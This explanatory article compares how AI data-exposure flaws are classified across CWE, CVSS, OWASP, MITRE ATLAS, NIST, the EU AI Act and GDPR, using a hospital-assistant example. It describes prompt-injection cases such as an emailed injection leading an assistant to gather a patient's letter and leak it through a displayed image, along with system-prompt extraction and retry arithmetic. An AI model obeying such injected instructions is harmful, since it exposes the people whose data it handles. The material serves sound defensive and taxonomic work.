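GitLab classified the private issue as CWE-1427, which identifies the mechanism well. Microsoft tagged EchoLeak as CWE-74, which is correct but vague because it covers every kind of injection and is two levels above CWE-1427.

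Mattermost's tag, CWE-1426, is the least helpful. According to the record, the software failed to restrict which domains the model could ask it to contact. That mistake has a specific fix, and CWE-918 appears to describe it better than an entry about checking AI output in general. The vendor may have chosen CWE-1426 because it mentions generative AI, the kind of misinterpretation MITRE worries about.

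None of the four vendors' tags is CWE-200, and a larger sample suggests this is typical. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examines 295 security advisories mentioning language models or related tools, which GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. The advisories cite 99 different CWE entries. Code injection (CWE-94) is the most common, with 24 occurrences. CWE-200 isn't in the top ten, and the lowest count there is 11, so it can appear in at most about 4% of the advisories.

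Exposure itself is more common than that. Shifat and colleagues read 100 of the advisories closely and classified 17 as involving the disclosure of sensitive information. The 100 came only from packages with a clear or possible link to language models, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, one would expect this gap if people followed MITRE's rule and tagged the mistake instead of the exposure it caused. Searching for CWE-200 to find out how often AI products expose information would miss most of the cases.

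The tags also don't show whether a language model had any part in a vulnerability. GitHub's advisories have no field for this, so the researchers had to examine all 133 affected packages by hand.

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) examined 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components and found that only 41 (1.4%) required a language model to do something during the attack. One of the others, a flaw in the widely used Transformers library, let an attacker run code on a victim's computer by getting the victim to load a malicious model file, and the model did not have to generate any text.

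Of the 41 vulnerabilities that needed a model, 65.9% had one of four injection tags (CWE-74, 77, 89 or 94). In 20 of them, software ran code or expressions that the model had written. In one case, an attacker could get an agent in the Langroid framework to write a malicious expression, which a data analysis library then evaluated. Only four involved unsafe display of the model's output, the route that EchoLeak used.

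Ma and colleagues also asked AI programming agents to repair these vulnerabilities, using 20 combinations of agent and model. Sixteen of them fixed no cases in at least one category, such as unsafe display or misuse of tools. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests, but not both. A correct CWE tag can show a developer where to make the repair, but it is still hard to block a model's harmful output without also blocking its useful output.

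Authorisation failures are more prominent in *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, an analysis by the software security company Safety of advisories for Python packages up to mid-2026. It attributes about a third of the bugs in AI frameworks to broken access control, missing authentication and users reaching other people's records by changing an identification number. Shifat and colleagues' top ten includes no authorisation entry. The two analyses cover different packages and periods, and Safety's figure combines several kinds of mistake, so both may be right.

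### Vulnerabilities without a record

Both academic studies cover open-source software, where records are most useful because every user has to install the fix. The provider of a hosted chatbot can repair the flaw on its own servers, so customers have nothing to install and the provider has less reason to publish a record.

The ChatGPT fault of March 2023 came from a bug in redis-py, an open-source library. The bug received a CVE record (CVE-2023-28858) because other developers who used the library had to update it. ChatGPT's users instead learned about the fault from OpenAI's public explanation.

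The CVE Program, which oversees CVE records, published guidance on AI vulnerabilities in February 2025. Its general rules already prevented the organisations that assign CVE numbers from deciding a case solely on the type of technology, and gave cloud services and AI as examples. A weakness in an AI product therefore qualifies for a number on the same terms as one in any other product, if someone can exploit it to cause harm. But the vendor often assigns the number itself, and may regard an extracted system prompt, for example, as harmless.

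Some companies now publish more vulnerability records than they have to. In 2024, Microsoft announced that it would issue records for critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to do anything. This policy is why EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed on its own servers, has a record.

Safety reports that 12% of the advisories it examined never received a CVE number, and that these were concentrated in open-source AI software. Counts based only on CVE records therefore probably understate the number of known flaws in AI products.

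### Scoring an attack that works only some of the time

Most records include a severity score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score combines the harm an attack could do with how easy the attack is to carry out. In version 3.1, the part for ease is

exploitability = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*.

*V* depends on where the attacker has to be, *C* on the complexity of the attack, *P* on the privileges the attacker needs, and *U* on whether a user has to take any action. EchoLeak needed only a network connection, without an account or a click, so *V*, *P* and *U* all have their highest value, 0.85. *C* has only two possible values, 0.77 for low complexity and 0.44 for high complexity.

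An attack has low complexity if the attacker can expect it to work repeatedly, and high complexity if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. An injection that a model obeys one time in ten doesn't clearly belong in either group. EchoLeak's exploitability score is 3.9 with low complexity and 2.2 with high. Rating its complexity as high instead of low would have reduced the US National Vulnerability Database's overall score from 7.5 to 5.9 and Microsoft's from 9.3 to 7.5.

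CVSS 4.0 separates obstacles, such as security measures, from conditions that an attack depends on, such as winning a race between two processes, which may take many attempts. An injection that works only occasionally resembles such a race, but the CVSS score doesn't include its success rate.

An attack's success rate matters most when each attempt takes a lot of effort or is easy to notice. If an emailed injection works 10% of the time and attempts are independent, 22 emails give the attacker a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²²). Sending 22 emails takes almost no effort, so this flaw is not much less serious than one that works every time. An attack that needs the victim to click a suspicious link on each attempt deserves a larger reduction in severity.

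Small tests also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. One of Rehberger's attacks on Claude Code succeeded in three of five runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. A report should therefore give the number of attempts as well as successes.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to account for features of AI agents that CVSS ignores. Version 0.5, from 2025, rates an agent from 0 to 1 on ten factors, including its autonomy, use of tools, memory and unpredictability, and adds them up. It then calculates

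AIVSS = (CVSS score + total for the ten factors) / 2 × *T*,

where *T* reflects how far attackers have already developed ways to exploit the flaw. Unpredictability raises this score because an unpredictable agent is harder to control. In CVSS, the same unpredictability can lower the score because it makes an attack less reliable. Both are reasonable judgements, but they are about different things, so a single number can hide a disagreement over which one matters. Because the formula takes an average, it can also give a serious flaw in a simple agent a lower score than CVSS would.

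Vendors' own criteria, such as Microsoft's, are mostly based on how sensitive the exposed data is. This suits deployments where the same flaw might expose either a leaflet or a patient's letter.

Assessing the software separately from the model can also help. To test repairs, Ma and colleagues replayed fixed examples of harmful output instead of waiting for a model to produce them. If an application loads an image from any address the model writes, it will do so every time, even if the model rarely writes a dangerous one. An update can change how often a model resists attacks, even if the rest of the application stays the same. MITRE therefore advises developers to run each prompt injection test several times and to repeat the tests whenever they change the model or its weights.

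## How do OWASP, MITRE ATLAS, NIST and the law classify these exposures?

A CWE number identifies the mistake behind a vulnerability, which developers need to know to repair it. OWASP instead ranks risks to help teams decide what to work on first. MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, and security teams use it to plan tests and monitoring. NIST, the American standards agency, publishes a taxonomy of attacks and voluntary guidance on managing risk. The law determines who must prevent an exposure and whom they must tell when one happens.

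One incident can therefore have a different label in each scheme without contradiction. The schemes do conflict in places, mostly over whether an exposure must involve an attacker and whether it must result from a fault in a product.

### From sixth place to second

OWASP's first list for language model applications, in 2023, put Sensitive Information Disclosure sixth. The 2025 edition moved it to second, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* reported, and it stayed there in the August 2026 edition. OWASP ranked the first two lists by practitioners' votes alone, so the rise shows growing concern among practitioners but doesn't show that leaks became more common.

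The definition has also become broader. OWASP's 2025 entry is mainly about data that a model reveals in its output. In the 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the risk is that a system exposes confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel. The displayed answer is only one such channel. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a summary from a company that sells testing tools, lists many others:

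- tool-call arguments, reasoning traces and retrieved passages;
- logs and telemetry (automatic reports on how software is running);
- embeddings;
- properties an outsider can observe, such as timing, token lengths, token probabilities and whether an answer came from a cache.

A hospital could reasonably test its assistant under the 2025 wording by reading the answers. Under the 2026 wording, it also has to check what the assistant sends to the prescription lookup, what engineers can read in the logs, and how quickly the supplier's servers respond. OWASP wants developers to apply the same classification and redaction rules to every channel as to the answer. Redaction works for text, such as Ines's name in a log, but it can't remove what a 40-millisecond delay reveals, so timing needs another remedy, such as a separate cache for each customer.

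The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man's *Artificial intelligence sensitive information disclosure* defines the category more narrowly, as information that a system reveals "through its outputs", although it mentions logs among the causes.

### Entries that overlap

Hidden Context Exposure, eighth on OWASP's 2026 list, replaces the older entry on system prompt leakage and covers all hidden context. It includes context that is inferred or reconstructed, so a paraphrase of the hospital's secret discount rule would count.

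SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a page from a security training company, rates severity from informational to critical. In one of its examples, a support chatbot's prompt includes an instruction to send customers with a certain tier code to a premium agent. An attacker who extracts the code can pose as a premium customer. In another example, the attacker obtains only the names and parameters of the tools. This reveals no secret, but the attacker can use the next injection to ask the model to call a specific tool by name.

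According to Invicti, revealing a password from the hidden context also counts as Sensitive Information Disclosure. The categories overlap for retrieval too. OWASP lists embeddings as a channel for disclosure, but has a separate entry, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, for searches that return another tenant's documents and attacks that recover text from embeddings.

A search can reveal information about another tenant's documents without returning them. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from another training company, explains that many systems search the whole index and apply access control afterwards. An outsider can then learn something from the number of results, their scores or the time the search took. Suppose a search for Ines's name and "HIV" finds two letters and a filter removes both. If the page shows no results but gives the total as two, the outsider can't read the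 letters but learns that they exist. Goguen and Meseguer's rule about the hidden file would also forbid this.

The attack on the ward's email fits at least three OWASP entries. The stranger's instructions are Prompt Injection (first on the list). The browser's automatic request for an image falls under Improper Output Handling (tenth), which now explicitly covers software that fetches addresses from a model's output. The leak of Ines's diagnosis is Sensitive Information Disclosure. OWASP's entries mix causes, weaknesses and consequences. This is acceptable in a list meant to raise awareness, but it makes the entries awkward to count.

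### When the model is an actor

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The 2026 edition of its older Top 10 for LLM Applications is the first to set a boundary between the two lists. The older list covers a model used as a component inside an application. Once the model can use tools, carry memory between sessions and cause effects elsewhere, the risk belongs on the agentic list.

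The hospital's assistant is a component when it uses a leaflet to answer a question, but it starts to look like an actor when it searches a ward's email and sends messages. OWASP advises reading both lists, which is sensible because many real incidents involve both kinds of behaviour.

OWASP's agentic list has no direct counterpart to Sensitive Information Disclosure. Its entries mostly describe how an agent goes wrong, and stolen data is one possible result. In Agent Goal Hijack, for example, an attacker changes the agent's goal. A hospital that used only this list could find the faults behind an exposure but would have no single heading for the data it lost. OWASP also keeps a list of data security risks for generative AI, so the same leak may fall under entries on three of its lists.

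### What 7,714 incidents can show

OWASP based its 2026 ranking on recorded incidents as well as practitioners' votes. According to ReversingLabs (2026), the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. It then built classifiers to sort them, but 1,075 incidents (about 14%) were too vague to use, leaving 6,639. OWASP gave incidents a quarter of the weight and votes three quarters, so that one year of imperfect data couldn't overturn the practitioners' judgement.

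OWASP can't simply have averaged the two rankings. Prompt injection came first in the vote but fell outside the top ten on incidents, so its average rank would be at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

A risk ranked second in both the vote and the incident count would average 2 and overtake prompt injection. Prompt injection's position must therefore reflect something other than its average rank, such as the size of its lead in the vote or a judgement that the incident count is misleading. Invicti points mainly to that judgement, since OWASP attributes the low count to successful defence, which it calls the "defense effect".

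The low count could also reflect how records are classified. EchoLeak would be filed under prompt injection if sorted by cause, but under disclosure if sorted by consequence. If many records describe only the consequence, as the one-sentence Intel record did, a count will overrepresent disclosure relative to the injections that led to it.

The sample is large enough that chance matters little. For a category with 10% of the incidents, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points. Selection is a larger problem, because a case such as a patient seeing someone else's letter enters the databases only if somebody notices it, reports it and publishes the details. The sources also count different things. A vulnerability record describes one flaw, however many deployments contain it, while a harm database usually records events.

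The data can support the claim that disclosure is common among reported failures, but not an estimate of how likely a particular assistant is to leak information, because nobody has counted the deployments that had no incident.

Invicti, Respan and Infosecurity Magazine all report that the vote and the incidents agreed closely on Sensitive Information Disclosure. This agreement makes its second place more credible than the vote alone would, although the voters may have read many of the same public reports. In an OWASP press release (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity instead says agreement was clearest on Excessive Agency, the entry on giving models too much power to act. The two accounts may refer to different comparisons, because disclosure kept its place while Excessive Agency moved up on both kinds of evidence.

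### The same number for different risks

OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so an entry's number can change between editions. LLM06 was Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023, Excessive Agency in 2025 and Unbounded Consumption (attackers running up costs or overloading a service) in 2026. A list of security controls from RAND, an American research institute, includes "LLM06: Sensitive Information Disclosure" without a year, so a reader who looked up LLM06 in the current edition would find advice on spending limits instead.

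MITRE keeps each CWE number attached to its entry even after renaming the entry, so CWE numbers don't have this problem. Respan advises testers to record the edition beside every OWASP number, and contracts and security questionnaires should include it too.

The 2026 edition also replaced the links in each OWASP entry with a single appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks, including CWE, ATLAS and two NIST documents, and gives the version of each. The only CWE reference on SecureFlag's page on Hidden Context Exposure is CWE-200. That choice is understandable because the page describes an exposure, but MITRE discourages using the tag for real vulnerabilities, and CWE-201 would be more informative for a developer dealing with a password in a prompt.

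OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released in September 2026, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ISO standards and the EU AI Act. A hospital that already follows an ISO standard could use it to see which of these vulnerabilities its existing controls address.

A link in such a table means that a control is relevant, not that it works. The links also need a lot of upkeep, since 51 entries and 25 frameworks make 1,275 possible pairs, and revising an entry or a framework can make some links wrong. Automatic matching may add errors. The unofficial *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, for example, derives some of its technique labels from keywords and warns readers to check first whether a threat applies.

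### How ATLAS describes an attack

ATLAS follows the pattern of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. It sorts techniques by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at that stage, such as gaining access, collecting data or getting data out. Each technique has a number that begins with AML.T. These are the main ones for exposure:

- LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057): the attacker writes prompts that make a model reveal private information, whether from its training data, a connected document store or other users.
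- Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056): the attacker obtains the developer's instructions from the model or from a configuration file.
- Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024): the attacker sends many ordinary queries and works out something from the responses. Its three variants are membership inference, reconstructing training data, and copying the model.
- LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077): the model's answer contains something, such as an image address, that sends data out when the user's software displays it.
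- Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086): the attacker gets an agent to send data through one of its own tools, such as email.
- Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025): the attacker steals files about or from an AI system by conventional methods.

ATLAS describes an attack as a sequence of techniques. The stranger who emailed the ward used indirect prompt injection, a form of AML.T0051, then had the assistant collect Ines's letter, and extracted the diagnosis through the displayed image. The hospital could look for each step by searching incoming email for hidden instructions, recording unusual combinations of searches, and watching for image requests to unfamiliar sites. A CWE tag on the same flaw would be more useful to the developer, but the monitoring team would learn little from it about what to watch for.

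MITRE ATLAS, which lists attack techniques, and OWASP, which ranks risks, treat system prompts differently. In AML.T0056, MITRE treats a prompt as valuable intellectual property that attackers may want. A separate technique covers learning about the prompt to plan further attacks. OWASP tells developers to assume that outsiders can discover the prompt. These positions are compatible, because an attacker may want a prompt even if its owner should never have relied on keeping it secret.

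ATLAS is of little use for classifying exposures that involve no attacker. In March 2023, a software bug in ChatGPT mixed up users' data, and some people saw other users' conversation titles without attacking anything. ATLAS doesn't cover that incident, or the one in which the recruiting agent sent a background check to the wrong manager.

### Attacks and risks in NIST's documents

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025 edition), covers predictive and generative systems separately. Predictive systems sort or score inputs, such as scans that may show a tumour. Privacy attacks on these systems include data reconstruction, membership inference, model extraction and property inference.

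In property inference, the attacker learns a fact about the training data as a whole. If a hospital trained a model on its own letters, a competitor might learn that a third came from the cancer ward. This would reveal business information without identifying any patient. Differential privacy offers little protection because it hides the contribution of individual records but preserves patterns across many of them, such as the share of letters from the cancer ward.

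For generative systems, NIST distinguishes direct attacks by the person typing the prompt from indirect injection through material the model reads. A direct attacker may try to extract training data or steal the system prompt and other context. An indirect injection may make the system leak its user's information. The distinction helps designers because the victims differ. In a direct attack, Ines would be trying to get information from the hospital, while in an indirect one, a stranger would use the hospital's assistant to get her information.

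NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024) covers a broader range of harms, which it groups into 12 risks. Its Data Privacy risk includes the leakage, unauthorised disclosure and de-anonymisation of personal data. Its Information Security risk includes attacks on the confidentiality of training data, code and model weights. Disclosing a discharge letter to the wrong person belongs mainly under privacy. The theft of a weights file belongs under security, though it could also expose personal data if the model had memorised such letters.

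The profile's description of privacy risk also covers a model that correctly infers personal details that nobody disclosed and that weren't in its training data. The assistant's guess that Ines was fasting for Ramadan therefore falls within NIST's privacy risk, although it probably isn't an exposure under CWE-200. NIST can define privacy this broadly because it advises organisations on what to consider, whereas MITRE's definition has to identify a mistake that somebody could find in a product.

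In December 2025, NIST also published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596). It applies the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The first is the most relevant to exposure. The draft describes outcomes, so an organisation still has to choose the checks that would, for example, keep a patient's letter out of the wrong context window.

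### Who has to prevent an exposure under the AI Act

NIST's documents are voluntary for private companies, but Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, their protections must cover "confidentiality attacks", along with poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. The Act doesn't define a confidentiality attack, but its introductory text gives membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model.

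The duty falls on the provider, which is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The provider of the hospital's assistant is most likely the software company. The hospital is a deployer and must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control. A hospital that put its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially changed it, could take on the provider's duties.

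Supplying the underlying model doesn't by itself make a company subject to Article 15 of the EU AI Act. If the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk, Article 55 requires the company to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the equipment it runs on.

All this depends on whether the assistant is high-risk. An assistant that only finds leaflets and appointment times probably isn't, but one that tells a particular patient not to combine two medicines may count as a medical device. AI in such a device is high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside body. The original Act set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing both dates.

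The article's cybersecurity paragraph is mostly about attackers. A fault that mixes up two patients' records fits better under the paragraph on robustness, which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults.

### When an exposure is a personal data breach

The GDPR applies to personal data whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 4 defines a personal data breach as a breach of security leading to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. A breach requires both a security failure and an effect on personal data, but it does not have to be intentional.

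A vulnerability becomes a breach only when something happens to the data. If the hospital's search shows Ines another patient's letter, that is a breach, even if she closes the page at once. EchoLeak apparently caused no breach, because Microsoft found no affected customers. An API key normally isn't personal data, so revealing one is a breach only if somebody uses it to reach patients' records.

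A data breach can occur without a flaw in a product. In August 2024, the Dutch data protection authority warned that it had received breach notifications about employees who had entered personal data into chatbots. In one case, an employee of a GP practice had entered patients' medical details against the practice's rules. Under CWE this is misuse, like the Samsung case, so no entry applies, but the practice still had to deal with it as a breach under the GDPR.

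Some privacy violations aren't breaches in this sense. If a supplier's staff read prompts as the contract allows, no security measure has failed. Ines might still have a strong complaint that the hospital had no right to agree to those terms.

Memorised data is harder to classify. If a hospital's model, fine-tuned on private letters, gives one patient's details to another, the hospital has disclosed them without authority and would be wise to treat this as a breach. If a general model repeats a phone number from an old public page, it is much less clear that anyone's security failed. The European Data Protection Board's view that a model can contain personal data would bring the number under the GDPR, but wouldn't settle whether repeating it is a breach.

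Once the hospital becomes aware of a breach, it normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, as it often is with health records, the hospital must also tell the patients. A supplier that handles the data for the hospital must report a breach to the hospital without undue delay. In November 2025, the Commission proposed requiring notification to the authority only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

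The hospital has to know which letters appeared in which answers to decide whom to tell. A log of document numbers and user accounts would usually be enough to trace a wrongly retrieved letter, even without the full text of the prompts. Logs won't help with an eavesdropper on the café's Wi-Fi, because the eavesdropping leaves no trace at the hospital.

### The frameworks side by side

The table matches each channel with the nearest entries. The matches are approximate, and a real incident may involve several rows.

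| Channel | OWASP 2026 | ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 | Personal data breach under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and logs | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Exfiltration via Cyber Means, if somebody steals the log | No close match, since the fault is outside the model | Yes, if an unauthorised person reads patients' text |
| Hidden context | Hidden Context Exposure; also Sensitive Information Disclosure for passwords | Extract LLM System Prompt | Theft of prompts and context | Only if the context includes personal data |
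| Retrieval and memory | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses; Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM Data Leakage | Theft of context, if the user seeks it | Yes, if a user sees another patient's record |
| Training data | Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM Data Leakage; Exfiltration via AI Inference API | Extraction of training data; membership inference | Probably for private letters; unclear for public pages |
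| Tool calls and displayed output | Prompt Injection; Improper Output Handling; Excessive Agency | LLM Response Rendering; Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Indirect prompt injection | Yes, once an outsider receives patients' data |
| Timing and traffic | Sensitive Information Disclosure | No close match for an eavesdropper | No close match for an eavesdropper | Arguable, and the hospital may never find out |

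Sensitive Information Disclosure could appear in every row of the OWASP column, because any channel can carry sensitive data. Like CWE-200, it identifies what was lost but not the fault that exposed it. A team that records a finding only as "LLM02:2026" can't tell from that label whether to repair a filter, a log or a cache. The entry can help a team decide that exposure deserves money and attention, but to fix the fault, the team also needs a more specific CWE number or a plain description.

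Timing and traffic analysis have the weakest coverage. OWASP now lists timing as a channel, but the techniques above don't cover guessing a conversation's topic from encrypted traffic. ATT&CK's general technique for network sniffing is closer. A hospital that built its tests only from the AI-specific catalogues could easily miss this channel, even though CWE's entry for observable discrepancies long predates LLM chatbots.

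Oversharing without an attacker is another gap. CWE has no good entry for it, and ATLAS doesn't cover it because ATLAS describes attacks. It can be classified as disclosure under OWASP, and NIST's risk profile covers it as a privacy risk. Whether it is a personal data breach depends on what the recipient was authorised to see. The hospital would have to write its own test, such as checking whether an agent includes a diagnosis when an employer asks only for dates of absence.

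### Does AI need its own taxonomy?

People who favour a separate taxonomy can point to failures that older categories fit badly, such as memorisation and the lack of a boundary between instructions and data. Entries written for ordinary software contain poor advice on these problems, and a developer who relies on those entries may never think to test for the problems. Shared names also help people communicate, so that a hospital can ask a vendor how it handles indirect prompt injection and expect to be understood.

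Most of the failures, however, are familiar. HackerDNA counts seven of OWASP's ten risks as recognisable web security problems, such as missing authorisation between tenants. The guide also says that conventional login flaws make retrieval risks worse, and cites two vulnerabilities in the retrieval products Milvus and RAGFlow, each with a severity score of 9.3. A team that treats these as a new kind of AI problem may overlook the ordinary fix. Each new separate list also makes it harder to see that two teams have found the same fault.

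OWASP was cautious about adding categories in 2026. For instance, it put instructions hidden in images and sound under Prompt Injection because it thought thin new categories would fragment the list. The same caution seems right for CWE entries. A new entry is worthwhile when it leads to a different test or repair. One for memorisation might, but one for "missing authorisation in a chatbot" would lead to the same permission check as CWE-862.

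The strongest practical argument for some kind of AI label is that these cases are hard to find without one, as Shifat and colleagues discovered with GitHub's advisories. Adding one field to vulnerability databases could solve that with less work than creating a separate taxonomy. The databases could keep the existing CWE number for the mistake and use the new field to record the model's part in the attack, with options such as "none", "received the malicious text" and "produced the harmful output". Researchers could then count AI-related exposures without moving every missing permission check into a new catalogue.
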